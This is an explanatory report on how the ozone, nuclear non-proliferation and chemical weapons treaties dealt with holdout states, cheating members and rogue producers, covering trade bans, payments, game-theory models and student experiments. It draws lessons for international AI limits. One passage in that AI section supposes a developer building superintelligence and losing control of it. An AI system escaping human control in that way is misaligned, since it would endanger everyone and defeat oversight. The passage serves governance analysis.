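# How global agreements on ozone, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons dealt with holdout states and noncompliant producers, and what this suggests for AI

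## The three agreements and the states outside them

Nearly every government has joined the Montreal Protocol, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which respectively limit gases that destroy the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so each agreement had to deal with governments that stayed out. Each also had to deal with members, or companies inside member states, that broke the rules. Their record interests people who want an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since some governments would probably refuse to join that too, and some developers would probably ignore it.

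### What each agreement restricts

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of each listed gas a country may produce and consume. The best known of these gases are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and break down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The treaty required developed countries to freeze their CFC consumption at its 1986 level, cut it to a quarter of that level by 1994 and end it by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries got a grace period. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

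No state remains outside the original Protocol, whose 198 parties include the European Union as well as its member states. But in 2016 the parties added the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Each party has to ratify the amendment separately. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) gave 173 ratifications. By mid-November there were 176, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so 22 parties had yet to ratify. China, India and the United States have all ratified it.

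The NPT divides its members into two classes. The five that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but commit to pursue disarmament. The others promise never to acquire any and accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, nor did South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011.

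North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, but the other parties have never settled whether the exit was valid. Arms Control Law's *Palestine* (2018) treats the departure as fact, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the non proliferation treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists North Korea among five states outside the treaty. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, a press summary from May 2026, gives a total of 191 parties, which must include North Korea. The UN's 193 members and two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine, make 195, and subtracting India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan leaves 191. The parties were still divided over North Korea at the 2026 conference, where Russia pushed to delete text on the country's weapons programme and South Korea objected, according to Chatham House's *Global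 cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The same rules apply to every member of the CWC. No member may develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and any member that has them must destroy them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Since many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents with almost no civilian purpose to compounds that industry makes in bulk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections. Its *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) lists four states outside the convention. NTI, a Washington research group on weapons of mass destruction, still had the same totals when it stopped updating its page in April 2026.

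| Agreement | Opened | In force | Parties at latest count | Outside | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 198 (July 2026) | None | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
| Kigali Amendment to the Protocol | October 2016 | January 2019 | 176 (November 2026) | Afghanistan, Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Iran, Iraq, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Libya, Monaco, Myanmar, Palestine, Qatar, Sudan, Suriname, Timor-Leste, Ukraine, Uzbekistan, Yemen | allAfrica |
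| NPT | July 1968 | March 1970 | 191 (May 2026) | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea disputed | United Nations |
| CWC | January 1993 | April 1997 | 193 (August 2025) | Egypt, Israel (signed in 1993, never ratified), North Korea, South Sudan | OPCW |

Only four or five of 195 states are outside the NPT, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, and more than a fifth of the world's people live in India and Pakistan alone. This is roughly what one should expect, since the states that most want what a treaty forbids have the most reason to stay out of it.

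### Late joiners, holdouts, cheats and secret producers

A non-party is any state that a treaty does not legally bind. A holdout is a state that could join but declines to, whether for years or permanently. Some holdouts eventually join. Angola became the CWC's 192nd party in 2015, eighteen years after the treaty took effect, according to The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*. Palestine filed its accession to the CWC at the end of December 2017 and, Arms Control Law reports, withdrew it on 8 January 2018. It joined later that year.

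A state that will join late looks much like one that never will. South Sudan's ambassador told the OPCW in 2017 that the country "has no reason to sit on the fence", according to OPCW's *South Sudan to Join Chemical Weapons Convention*. Eight years later it still had not joined, though it sent two observers to the annual conference. Israel sent six, and North Korea did not formally respond to the organisation's approaches. Diplomats can guess a state's intentions from such signals, but they sometimes guess wrong. When the Montreal Protocol's technical panel estimated how much money developing countries would need for 2027 to 2029, it assumed that all 19 of those still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. After a question from Japan, the panel conceded that this was optimistic.

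A noncompliant party is a state that has joined an agreement but breaks its rules. Syria, which joined the CWC in 2013, is the clearest case under that treaty. It declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical agent, which international teams eliminated, but the Arms Control Association lists further chemicals that Syria never declared. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. In December 2024, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in the country. The members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

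Iran may be about to go from being a party accused of violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty to being a state outside it. Xinhua's *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for what the agency regards as a breach of its non-proliferation duties. Iran's delegate called the resolution a political tool with serious legal and factual flaws. Members of Iran's parliament have since debated leaving the treaty. On 23 November, the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party and had not decided whether to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). If Iran left, inspectors would lose the legal basis on which they now demand access.

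A noncompliant producer is a firm, laboratory or network that makes a controlled item in breach of the rules, with or without its government's knowledge. Treaties reach these producers only indirectly, through their governments. The CWC requires each member to pass a law forbidding its residents to do what the state itself may not do, and the Montreal Protocol has required since 1997 that governments license imports and exports of the listed gases. A government that is willing to enforce such rules but has few inspectors can still be cheated by producers in its own country.

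Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government is deceiving them or is itself being deceived. According to the Ozone Secretariat, atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than governments report, and the Montreal parties asked for more scientific work on the gap at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali. A factory may be hiding emissions from its own ministry, the ministry may be under-reporting, or the bookkeeping may be poor, and the size of the gap alone does not show which.

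The remedies differ. A slow government may need only staff and money. Members have to either offer a determined holdout better terms or contain it. A noncompliant party, unlike a holdout, has agreed to inspections and has privileges that the other members can withdraw. A rogue factory is a matter for the police, and its government may be the members' best ally.

These labels describe a state's position under one treaty, so the same state can have different labels under different treaties. North Korea is a holdout from the CWC and a disputed case under the NPT, but it belongs to the Montreal Protocol, where it has been a noncompliant party. In November 2025 the other members of the Protocol suspended its right to trade with them in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of refrigerants. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records this as the first suspension of its kind under the Protocol.

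### Free riding and leakage

Suppose one country had stayed outside the Montreal Protocol in the 1990s. Its people would have benefited from the recovering ozone layer while its factories kept using CFCs and paid nothing for substitutes. Benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost is called free riding. Now suppose refrigerator makers in the member states had moved their plants to that country to escape the new rules. If the members cut their CFC use by 100 tonnes and the relocated plants added 30 tonnes, total use would fall by only 70 tonnes. This shift of a restricted activity to places outside the agreement is called leakage. It does more damage than free riding alone because it undoes part of the members' cuts and gives the outsider new factories that it would lose by joining.

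The Protocol defines a member's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, not counting gas already inside manufactured products. A member could therefore have reported falling consumption of CFCs while importing more refrigerators that contained them. Rules about members' own consumption could not close that gap, which is one reason the negotiators also banned members from trading the controlled goods with non-parties.

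Exporters of nuclear and chemical technology use a different method, supplier controls. The few countries that make a necessary input agree to limit its export, and these limits affect even buyers that have signed no agreement. One example is the Australia Group, in which governments informally coordinate export controls on chemical weapons ingredients and equipment. NTI notes that some CWC members resent it because it can restrict their trade even when they are in good standing with the convention.

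### How much one missing state matters

Ozone loss is a cumulative harm that grows with the sum of everyone's activity, so the Protocol's preamble sets out to control "total global emissions". If an agreement covers 95 per cent of emissions and the rest do not grow, its members can remove most of the problem without the last 5 per cent. A small state outside the agreement is therefore mainly a problem of fairness. A large one can add substantially to the harm, and so can a small one if production moves there from member states (leakage).

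Single-actor harm is harm that one outsider can cause alone. Here the outsider's share of world production says little about the damage it can do, and the relevant quantity is the chance that anybody at all does it. If each uncovered state *i* has an independent probability *pᵢ* of causing the disaster over some period, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

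Suppose ten states are outside an agreement. One has a 20 per cent chance of causing the disaster and the other nine have a 1 per cent chance each, so the combined risk is about 27 per cent. Assume, generously, that joining brings a state's risk to zero. If the nine safer states join, the risk falls to 20 per cent. If only the dangerous one joins, it falls to about 9 per cent. Counting members makes the first result look far better, with nine new members against one, although it reduces the risk much less. When one state alone can cause the disaster, the remaining risk is at least that of the most dangerous state outside the agreement.

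North Korea shows how the harm one state can do varies across these agreements. It produces a tiny part of the world's HCFCs, so its breach of the Montreal Protocol threatens compliance with the treaty more than it threatens the ozone layer. Its nuclear weapons could destroy a city whatever other states do. Chemical weapons fall between the two, because one government can kill thousands of people with them, but mostly within reach of its own forces. When one state can do serious harm alone, its legal status also matters less, since a secret programme in a member state, such as Syria's, can do as much damage as an open one outside the treaty.

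### The question for AI

People who favour international limits on AI disagree about how many developers the limits must reach. One camp believes they must cover every capable developer, because a single developer could endanger everyone by building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) and losing control of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

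Others hold that covering the leaders is enough. Frontier AI requires thousands of specialised chips because it takes so much training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that most of the development happens in the United States and China. On this view, rules for a handful of companies would govern the most capable systems at any given time, and the leaders could use their head start to prepare for what other developers build later. Some of AI's harms, such as data centres' electricity use, are also cumulative, so a small developer outside the rules adds little to them.

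Much of the disagreement is about what harm a developer could still do if it lags behind the leaders. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, a developer two years behind reaches it two years later, so an agreement that covers only the leaders delays the danger by two years. But if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, a developer who is always two years behind may never pose it.

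## Theory and laboratory games: when penalties on outsiders work

No court or police force can make a government join a treaty. Other governments can only make joining more attractive or staying out less so. Economists and political scientists study how they might do this, mostly using simplified models in which each country chooses whatever benefits it most, and occasionally using experiments in which paid students play the countries. This research can show which threats a government would have reason to carry out and how many members a treaty needs before other countries want to join, though it can't predict what a particular country, such as North Korea, will do next.

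### Joining, complying and changing anything

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get members to comply, and require them to behave very differently than they would have without it. Doing only one or two of these is easy. Nearly every country belongs to the UN's framework convention on climate change, and compliance is perfect, because the convention doesn't require anyone to cut emissions.

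Improving a treaty in one respect tends to weaken it in another. The economist Scott Barrett's main example was the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan worried about leakage and demanded generous credit for the carbon that their land absorbs. This concession kept both countries in the agreement but reduced the agreement's effect. Kyoto also made compliance easier by letting countries above their limits buy spare allowances from Russia and other formerly communist states. Those states' limits were far above their emissions, so the purchases might not lower the world's emissions at all. Barrett expected tougher penalties to have a similar side effect, since governments that fear punishment for missing a target will negotiate an easier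 one.

Under Kyoto's penalty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next one. But governments had yet to negotiate the next period's limits, and each country had to consent to its own. An offender could insist on a looser limit that cancelled the penalty, or it could miss the new limit too and carry the debt forward again. Barrett thought the penalty could not deter anyone because the offender had to impose it on itself. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its target, and its government had given up on meeting the target. Other members could also suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but if the offender was a large seller, this would raise the price of permits and hurt the countries that needed to buy them.

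Barrett contrasted this with a dispute over steel. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit. These were due to begin in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might matter a great deal. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline. The European Union was the injured party, and it both controlled the penalty and had good reason to use it.

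### When a threat is believable

Most penalties also hurt whoever imposes them. An earlier article by Barrett, *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), explains why this problem gets worse as the stakes rise. Only a heavy punishment will deter a country that gains a lot by breaking the rules, but a heavier punishment usually hurts the punishers more, which makes them less likely to impose it. Once the breach has happened, the other countries may do better to forgive it and renegotiate. Barrett concluded that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

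Members may prefer a trade ban on non-parties to open trade, even after an outsider has refused to give in. They lose customers and suppliers, but the ban prevents leakage, the movement of their industry to the outsider. Barrett thought this was the main reason other governments believed the threat in the Montreal Protocol. He doubted that a similar ban would work for the climate, because making almost any product releases greenhouse gases and customs officers can't tell how much by looking at it.

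Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, does not see free riding as the central problem. She told Inside Climate News, for *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that the "first order problem" is the fossil fuel industry's hold over domestic politics. Barrett's models can't settle this dispute because they treat each country as a single decision-maker. If Green is right, a penalty matters mostly through the companies it hurts or helps. A ban might still work by turning a holdout's exporters into a lobby for joining, but it would do little where the producers of the banned product have more influence than the exporters.

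### A worked example with ten countries

Suppose ten identical countries are considering a treaty. Joining reduces a country's payoff by 10, but its restraint adds 2 to every country's payoff, including its own. If all ten join, each gains 20 and loses 10, so each is 10 better off than with no treaty. But whatever the others do, a country that joins gains only 2 from its own restraint. It would be 8 better off staying out, so no country joins.

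Now add a trade ban that costs each side 2 for every pair made up of a member and a non-member. Take one country, and let *k* be the number of the other nine that are inside. Its results are

- if it joins: 2(*k* + 1) − 10 − 2(9 − *k*) = 4*k* − 26
- if it stays out: 2*k* − 2*k* = 0.

The last term on each line is the loss from the trade ban. A member loses trade with the 9 − *k* countries outside, and an outsider loses trade with the *k* members. Joining loses a country 2 if six others are inside and gains it 2 if seven are, so a country wants to join only when *k* is at least 7. Without the ban, a country always does better by staying out, but with it each country wants to do what most of the others do. The game could end with everyone inside or everyone outside. All ten countries prefer the first outcome, but a country that joined alone would lose 26.

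Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, give a general formula for the tipping point when both sides lose trade. It is half the number of other countries, plus the net cost of joining divided by twice the trade loss per pair. Here that is 4.5 + 8/4 = 6.5. If the trade loss were 10 per pair instead of 2, the tipping point would fall only to 4.9. No ban of this kind can push it below 4.5, however harsh, because the early members lose trade too. A ban fails altogether if it is too mild. In this example, each side must lose about 0.9 per pair before even the last country gains by joining. Once the penalty is well above that minimum, adding members helps much more than making the penalty harsher, which achieves little.

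Treaty drafters can solve the early joiners' problem with an entry-into-force threshold, which means the treaty binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it. A government can then ratify early at no risk. If the threshold is seven, the three remaining countries each gain by joining as soon as the treaty takes effect. If those three stayed away, however, each of the seven would lose 2 (14 in benefits, minus 10 for joining, minus 6 in lost trade). Cautious drafters might therefore choose eight, because eight members gain even if nobody else joins.

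The countries in this example are identical, but real holdouts are unusual by definition. When the other nine have joined, a state loses 10 by staying out, so it will stay out only if holding out is worth more than 10 extra to it. The treaty survives one such holdout, because each of the nine members still gains 6 from belonging alongside the other eight. With two determined holdouts, each remaining member gains 2. With three, each would lose 2, and the treaty collapses even though seven countries would have liked it to succeed.

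This tolerance depends on each member's restraint doing some good by itself, as it does when the harm is cumulative. Suppose instead, as an extreme version of single-actor harm, that every country gets 20 if all ten join and nothing otherwise. Full membership is still worth 10 to each country, and the last country would want to join even without a ban. But if one determined holdout stayed out, the other nine would each lose 10. They would have to change that state's mind, stop it by force or abandon the treaty.

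### What students did in the laboratory

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, a behavioural economist, tested whether people reach the better outcome in games like this one. They recruited 600 undergraduates at two German universities and put them in groups of five. Each player repeatedly handed in either a red card, which helped the whole group, or a black one, which didn't. In the ordinary game, black always earned a player 3 tokens more than red, though everyone did better if all five played red. In the linked game, players who handed in different colours also lost the gains from trading with each other. When those gains were high, red earned a player more than black if at least three of the other four played red. When they were low, all four had to play red.

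Every group played five rounds of the ordinary game, then voted four times on whether to link, with five more rounds after each vote. In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose the linked game on everyone, and each player could still play either card. In others, linking needed a majority of three or four, depending on the tipping point, and those who had voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds. This second rule imitates a treaty with an entry-into-force threshold. Each row of the table covers 20 groups. The "red cards" figure is the share of red cards in the groups that linked.

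| Who could impose linking | Gains from trade | Groups linking at first vote | Red cards | Groups linking at last vote | Red cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one player | High | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Three players, bound by their vote | High | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Any one player | Low | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Four players, bound by their vote | Low | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

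Groups tried linking sooner when one player could force it on them, but they often failed. With low gains from trade, all 20 of these groups linked at the first vote and then averaged 10.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had averaged before. Groups rarely recovered from a failure. Across both versions of the one-player rule, after 15 of 18 failures the group either failed again or abandoned the linked game. Groups that needed a majority took longer to link, but nearly always succeeded once they did.

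Part of that success came from the rules of the experiment, since anyone who had voted to link had to play red. Barrett and Dannenberg defend this rule by arguing that international law obliges states to carry out treaties in force, but a treaty designer also needs to know whether states will do so. The results from a further 40 groups are more informative. In these groups a majority could link but nobody was bound afterwards, and they did no better than the groups in which one player decided. In the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that success requires both a majority's agreement and that majority's commitment.

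The experiment supports the logic of thresholds fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence about real holdouts. All five players faced the same payoffs, so none had a special reason to stay out. They saw each other's cards after every round, so nobody could cheat in secret. Players had perhaps 20 euros at stake and no voters or generals to answer to. The game also left out leakage, which is supposed to make a ban credible, and Barrett and Dannenberg say that this needs further study. Above all, they chose the payoffs so that linking could work. An experiment with students can't show whether a real ban would hurt a government enough to change its behaviour, because that depends on what the government would lose and how badly it wants what is forbidden.

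Retaliation is another weak point. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders' goods, and assumed that the outsiders had agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg do not find that promise credible. In their model, retaliation raises the tipping point or removes the incentive to join. A club that misjudged this could end up in a trade war without helping the climate.

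### Holdouts that need a separate deal, or a threat

Governments have other ways to deal with a state that wants a weapon badly enough to ignore a general penalty. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, modelled the NPT as an offer from the nuclear powers to pairs of rival states. If only one rival builds the bomb, it gains influence worth *z* and pays a building cost *c*, while the other loses *z*. If both build it, each loses *c* and gains nothing. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state joins if

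*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

If building a bomb costs 3, a state whose rivalry makes the bomb worth 3 will join the treaty without any incentive. A state for which it is worth 5 needs rewards and penalties that add up to 2, and one for which it is worth 20 needs 17. Offering every state 17 would be wasteful. The nuclear powers do better to write a treaty with small incentives for the easy cases and add private deals, such as a promise of military protection, for the middling ones. They leave out the states that would need the largest incentives and, in some circumstances, punish them. On this account, a sensibly designed treaty should be expected to have a few holdouts, because its founders have decided not to offer what it would take to include them.

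Verdier assumes that the punishment is believable, so his model can't show whether it would be. He also had to assume that making threats leaves the nuclear powers worse off, since otherwise they could secure everyone's obedience by threatening "a hellish punishment" that they never had to carry out. He treats these powers as a single player, although the United States and the Soviet Union were separate ones.

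*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) models relations between the two superpowers. Political scientists had described the NPT either as a grand bargain, which most states accept willingly, or as a cartel, which the strong impose on the weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had to be both. In their model, most states would rather have few nuclear powers than many, and will give up the bomb if they expect their rivals to do the same. A few want it regardless and have to be coerced. Coercion is a burden, and a superpower that restrains its own friends will feel cheated if the other indulges its friends, so the two have to collude.

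Some invented numbers show how the parts depend on each other. Suppose that stopping one state determined to get the bomb takes resources worth 16 and benefits each of two superpowers by 10. Neither will do it alone, but if they contribute equally, each comes out 2 ahead. Suppose also that they can spare only enough money and attention to coerce five states. The arrangement then works if five states are determined to get the bomb and fails if fifty are. It also makes the willing states' restraint more secure, because they can expect the superpowers to stop the exceptions.

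Coe and Vaynman found support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the NPT, and they conclude that the treaty has substantially reduced proliferation. Historians have disputed their account of why the collusion began, which they trace to the superpowers' bad experiences with newly nuclear allies, France and China. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Leopoldo Nuti objected that Moscow worried mainly about Germany, and that the United States changed its mind because Soviet missiles could now reach it. If Nuti is right, the cooperation depended on a particular military balance and is therefore harder to copy.

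The model also assumes two superpowers. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asked what would happen if the United States became unwilling to pay for enforcement, or if China did not share its aims. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, raises a similar doubt. Only nine of the more than 30 states that have explored nuclear weapons have them, but it suggests that the NPT's success "may be a product of the times". Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia, and argues that their rivalry is eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation has relied on. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this erosion should worry the treaty's supporters more than the number of states outside it.

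### Help or enforcement for members that break the rules

Scholars have argued for decades over whether treaties need penalties for members that break the rules, not just for states that stay out. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that penalties for members are mostly unnecessary. In their view, states generally keep their agreements, and when they fail it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social or economic conditions have changed beyond its control. They favored money, technical help, better ways to settle disputes and enough openness for members to see what the others are doing. They argued that punishment burdens the states that impose it, that strong states can use it only against weak ones, and that it may start a long exchange of reprisals over a minor breach.

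Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high but argued that this proved little. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts at home and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which commitments to make, and if they avoid those they would be tempted to break, they will have an excellent compliance record with hardly any enforcement.

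The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. If the agreed cut is 5 per cent, the threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to stop cheating. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer suspensions. Even the threat to end the deal forever can't support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figure depends on their assumptions and doesn't apply to any real treaty, but the pattern is general. The calculation also assumes that the injured country carries out the punishment. If threats of heavy punishment are as hard to believe as Barrett thinks, the largest cut they can support is smaller.

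The history of trade agreements fits this argument well. Under the old rules a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Arms control fits less well. The superpowers' early missile treaties were shallow and had no enforcement, as Downs and colleagues would predict. But later treaties also had no enforcement provisions, and they abolished whole classes of missile in Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway. They may be right, but almost any case that doesn't fit can be explained away by guessing what would have happened without the treaty.

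They also classed the Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing Barrett's own early work and a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, which held that polluters had only written down cuts they were ready to make voluntarily. By 2008, however, Barrett believed the treaty had made a huge difference and looked easy only in hindsight. How much credit the treaty's trade ban deserves depends partly on which view is right.

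Downs and colleagues are right about the causes of cheating at least some of the time. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which capped the size of warships, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 3,000 tons over the limit. Neither navy had misread the treaty or lacked the capacity to build smaller ships. Openness alone may not be enough, either. Inside Climate News describes another of Barrett and Dannenberg's games, in which players pledged poker chips towards avoiding a shared catastrophe. When players could review and criticise each other's pledges, they promised more but gave barely any more.

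None of this refutes Chayes and Chayes where a government really lacks staff or money, since fining it won't train its customs inspectors. Offering help can sometimes distinguish such a government from a cheat, because a government that wants to comply has every reason to accept, while a cheat has reason to keep foreign experts away.

Barrett thought that both sides had neglected participation. A member can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, so a penalty for cheating is useless if it is worse than being outside the treaty, because the offender will leave. But if members can make being outside bad enough to keep a state in, they can also deter it from cheating, since any breach smaller than leaving needs only a smaller punishment.

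That reasoning requires members to notice the breach. In Verdier's model, a state that joins and secretly builds a bomb has a probability *q* of escaping detection and keeping its reward. The reward and the penalty for cheating together must then be worth at least (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*). If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, members have to offer or threaten four times as much as they would if inspectors caught every cheat, and larger threats are less credible.

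## Case histories: the Montreal Protocol's trade ban and payments

The Montreal Protocol gave governments two reasons to join. Its members would stop trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 the richer members promised to pay poorer ones' costs of switching to substitutes. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries had joined by then. By September 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and the 24 states still outside had about 120 million people between them and no significant production or use of the chemicals. These figures come from *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. It is hard to say how much of the growth in membership came from the ban and how much from the payments, because the two came within six months of each other, while companies were also bringing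 substitutes to market.

### What members may not trade with outsiders

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the current text of the trade rules, which came into force in stages. From 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect, members could no longer import CFCs or halons (related gases used in fire extinguishers) from countries outside the treaty. A chemical company that moved to one of these countries to escape the limits would lose its customers at home. This first step did not affect outside countries that only imported CFCs, since members could still sell to them.

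According to the OECD study, the 1987 treaty originally banned only developing members from exporting to non-parties. Developed members could continue exporting, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when they calculated their own consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-party would have to report consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80, so each sale would use up an allowance that its own industries needed. This was meant to give exporters a reason to press their customers to join. Later amendments replaced this arrangement with an outright ban on exports to non-parties, which for the main CFCs and halons began on 1 January 1993.

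These rules made joining an easy choice for a poor country that imported its CFCs. If it stayed out, it would lose its supply from members all at once. If it joined and used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, it had ten years longer than the rich countries to phase the chemicals out, with no binding limit until a freeze in 1999. Developed members could also produce up to 15 per cent above their own limits to supply it, so such a country could get more CFCs by joining than by staying out.

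Manufactured goods were harder to restrict. Members drew up a list of products containing CFCs or halons, including refrigerators, air conditioners for cars and buildings, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards. The list took effect in May 1992, and members had a year to stop importing these goods from non-members. But any member could opt out by objecting to the list. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, warned that the opt-out and the long delays would seriously weaken the incentive to join. Members never made similar lists for the chemicals they added later, because they expected to phase out those chemicals before an import ban could begin and the main producers had joined by then.

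The most ambitious step would have extended the trade ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them. In the late 1980s these included a wide range of goods, from electronics, which manufacturers cleaned with CFC solvents, to flash-frozen food. The treaty gave members until January 1994 to decide whether such a ban was feasible. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some products, at great expense, but that solvents used on electronics left no detectable trace. It concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer, and members dropped the plan that year.

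The rules on technology are looser still. Members promise to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals "to the fullest practicable extent", and to give no new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing substitutes, is exempt. A government may not help to finance the sale of a CFC factory to a non-party, but the article does not forbid the sale itself. Gallagher reports that the major producers in Western Europe, North America and Australia also pledged not to sell or license manufacturing technology to non-parties, although their pledge did not cover whole production facilities.

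### Outsiders that comply and members that lag behind

Paragraph 8 of the article lets members trade with a non-party if their annual meeting finds that the non-party fully complies with the treaty's limits and has supplied data to prove it. Governments used this exemption quite often in the early years. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that the treaty's Implementation Committee had considered data from 22 states by the end of 1995 and accepted 13 of them. A government with a political reason not to sign could therefore avoid the ban by proving that it met the same limits as members.

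The exemption also helps members defend the ban under world trade law, which generally forbids countries from treating the same product differently based on its origin. According to the OECD study, members can argue that they are discriminating against states that don't comply, whether or not those states have signed. By 1997 no government had brought a trade dispute over the ban, so this argument had not been tested.

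Paragraph 9 defines "non-party" separately for each substance. The members have amended the Protocol several times to add chemicals, and each amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A state that has not ratified an amendment is therefore a non-party for the chemicals it added, even if that state has belonged to the Protocol from the beginning. Otherwise a government could join once and ignore every later addition without losing any trade. In 1997, 163 states belonged to the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* dates universal ratification of the Protocol to 2009 and of its first four amendments to 2014.

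### South Korea and Taiwan: exporters under threat

South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the standard example of a country that joined because of the trade ban. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and according to the OECD study it could probably have become self-sufficient. A ban on selling it CFCs would then have had little effect. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, belonged to the treaty.

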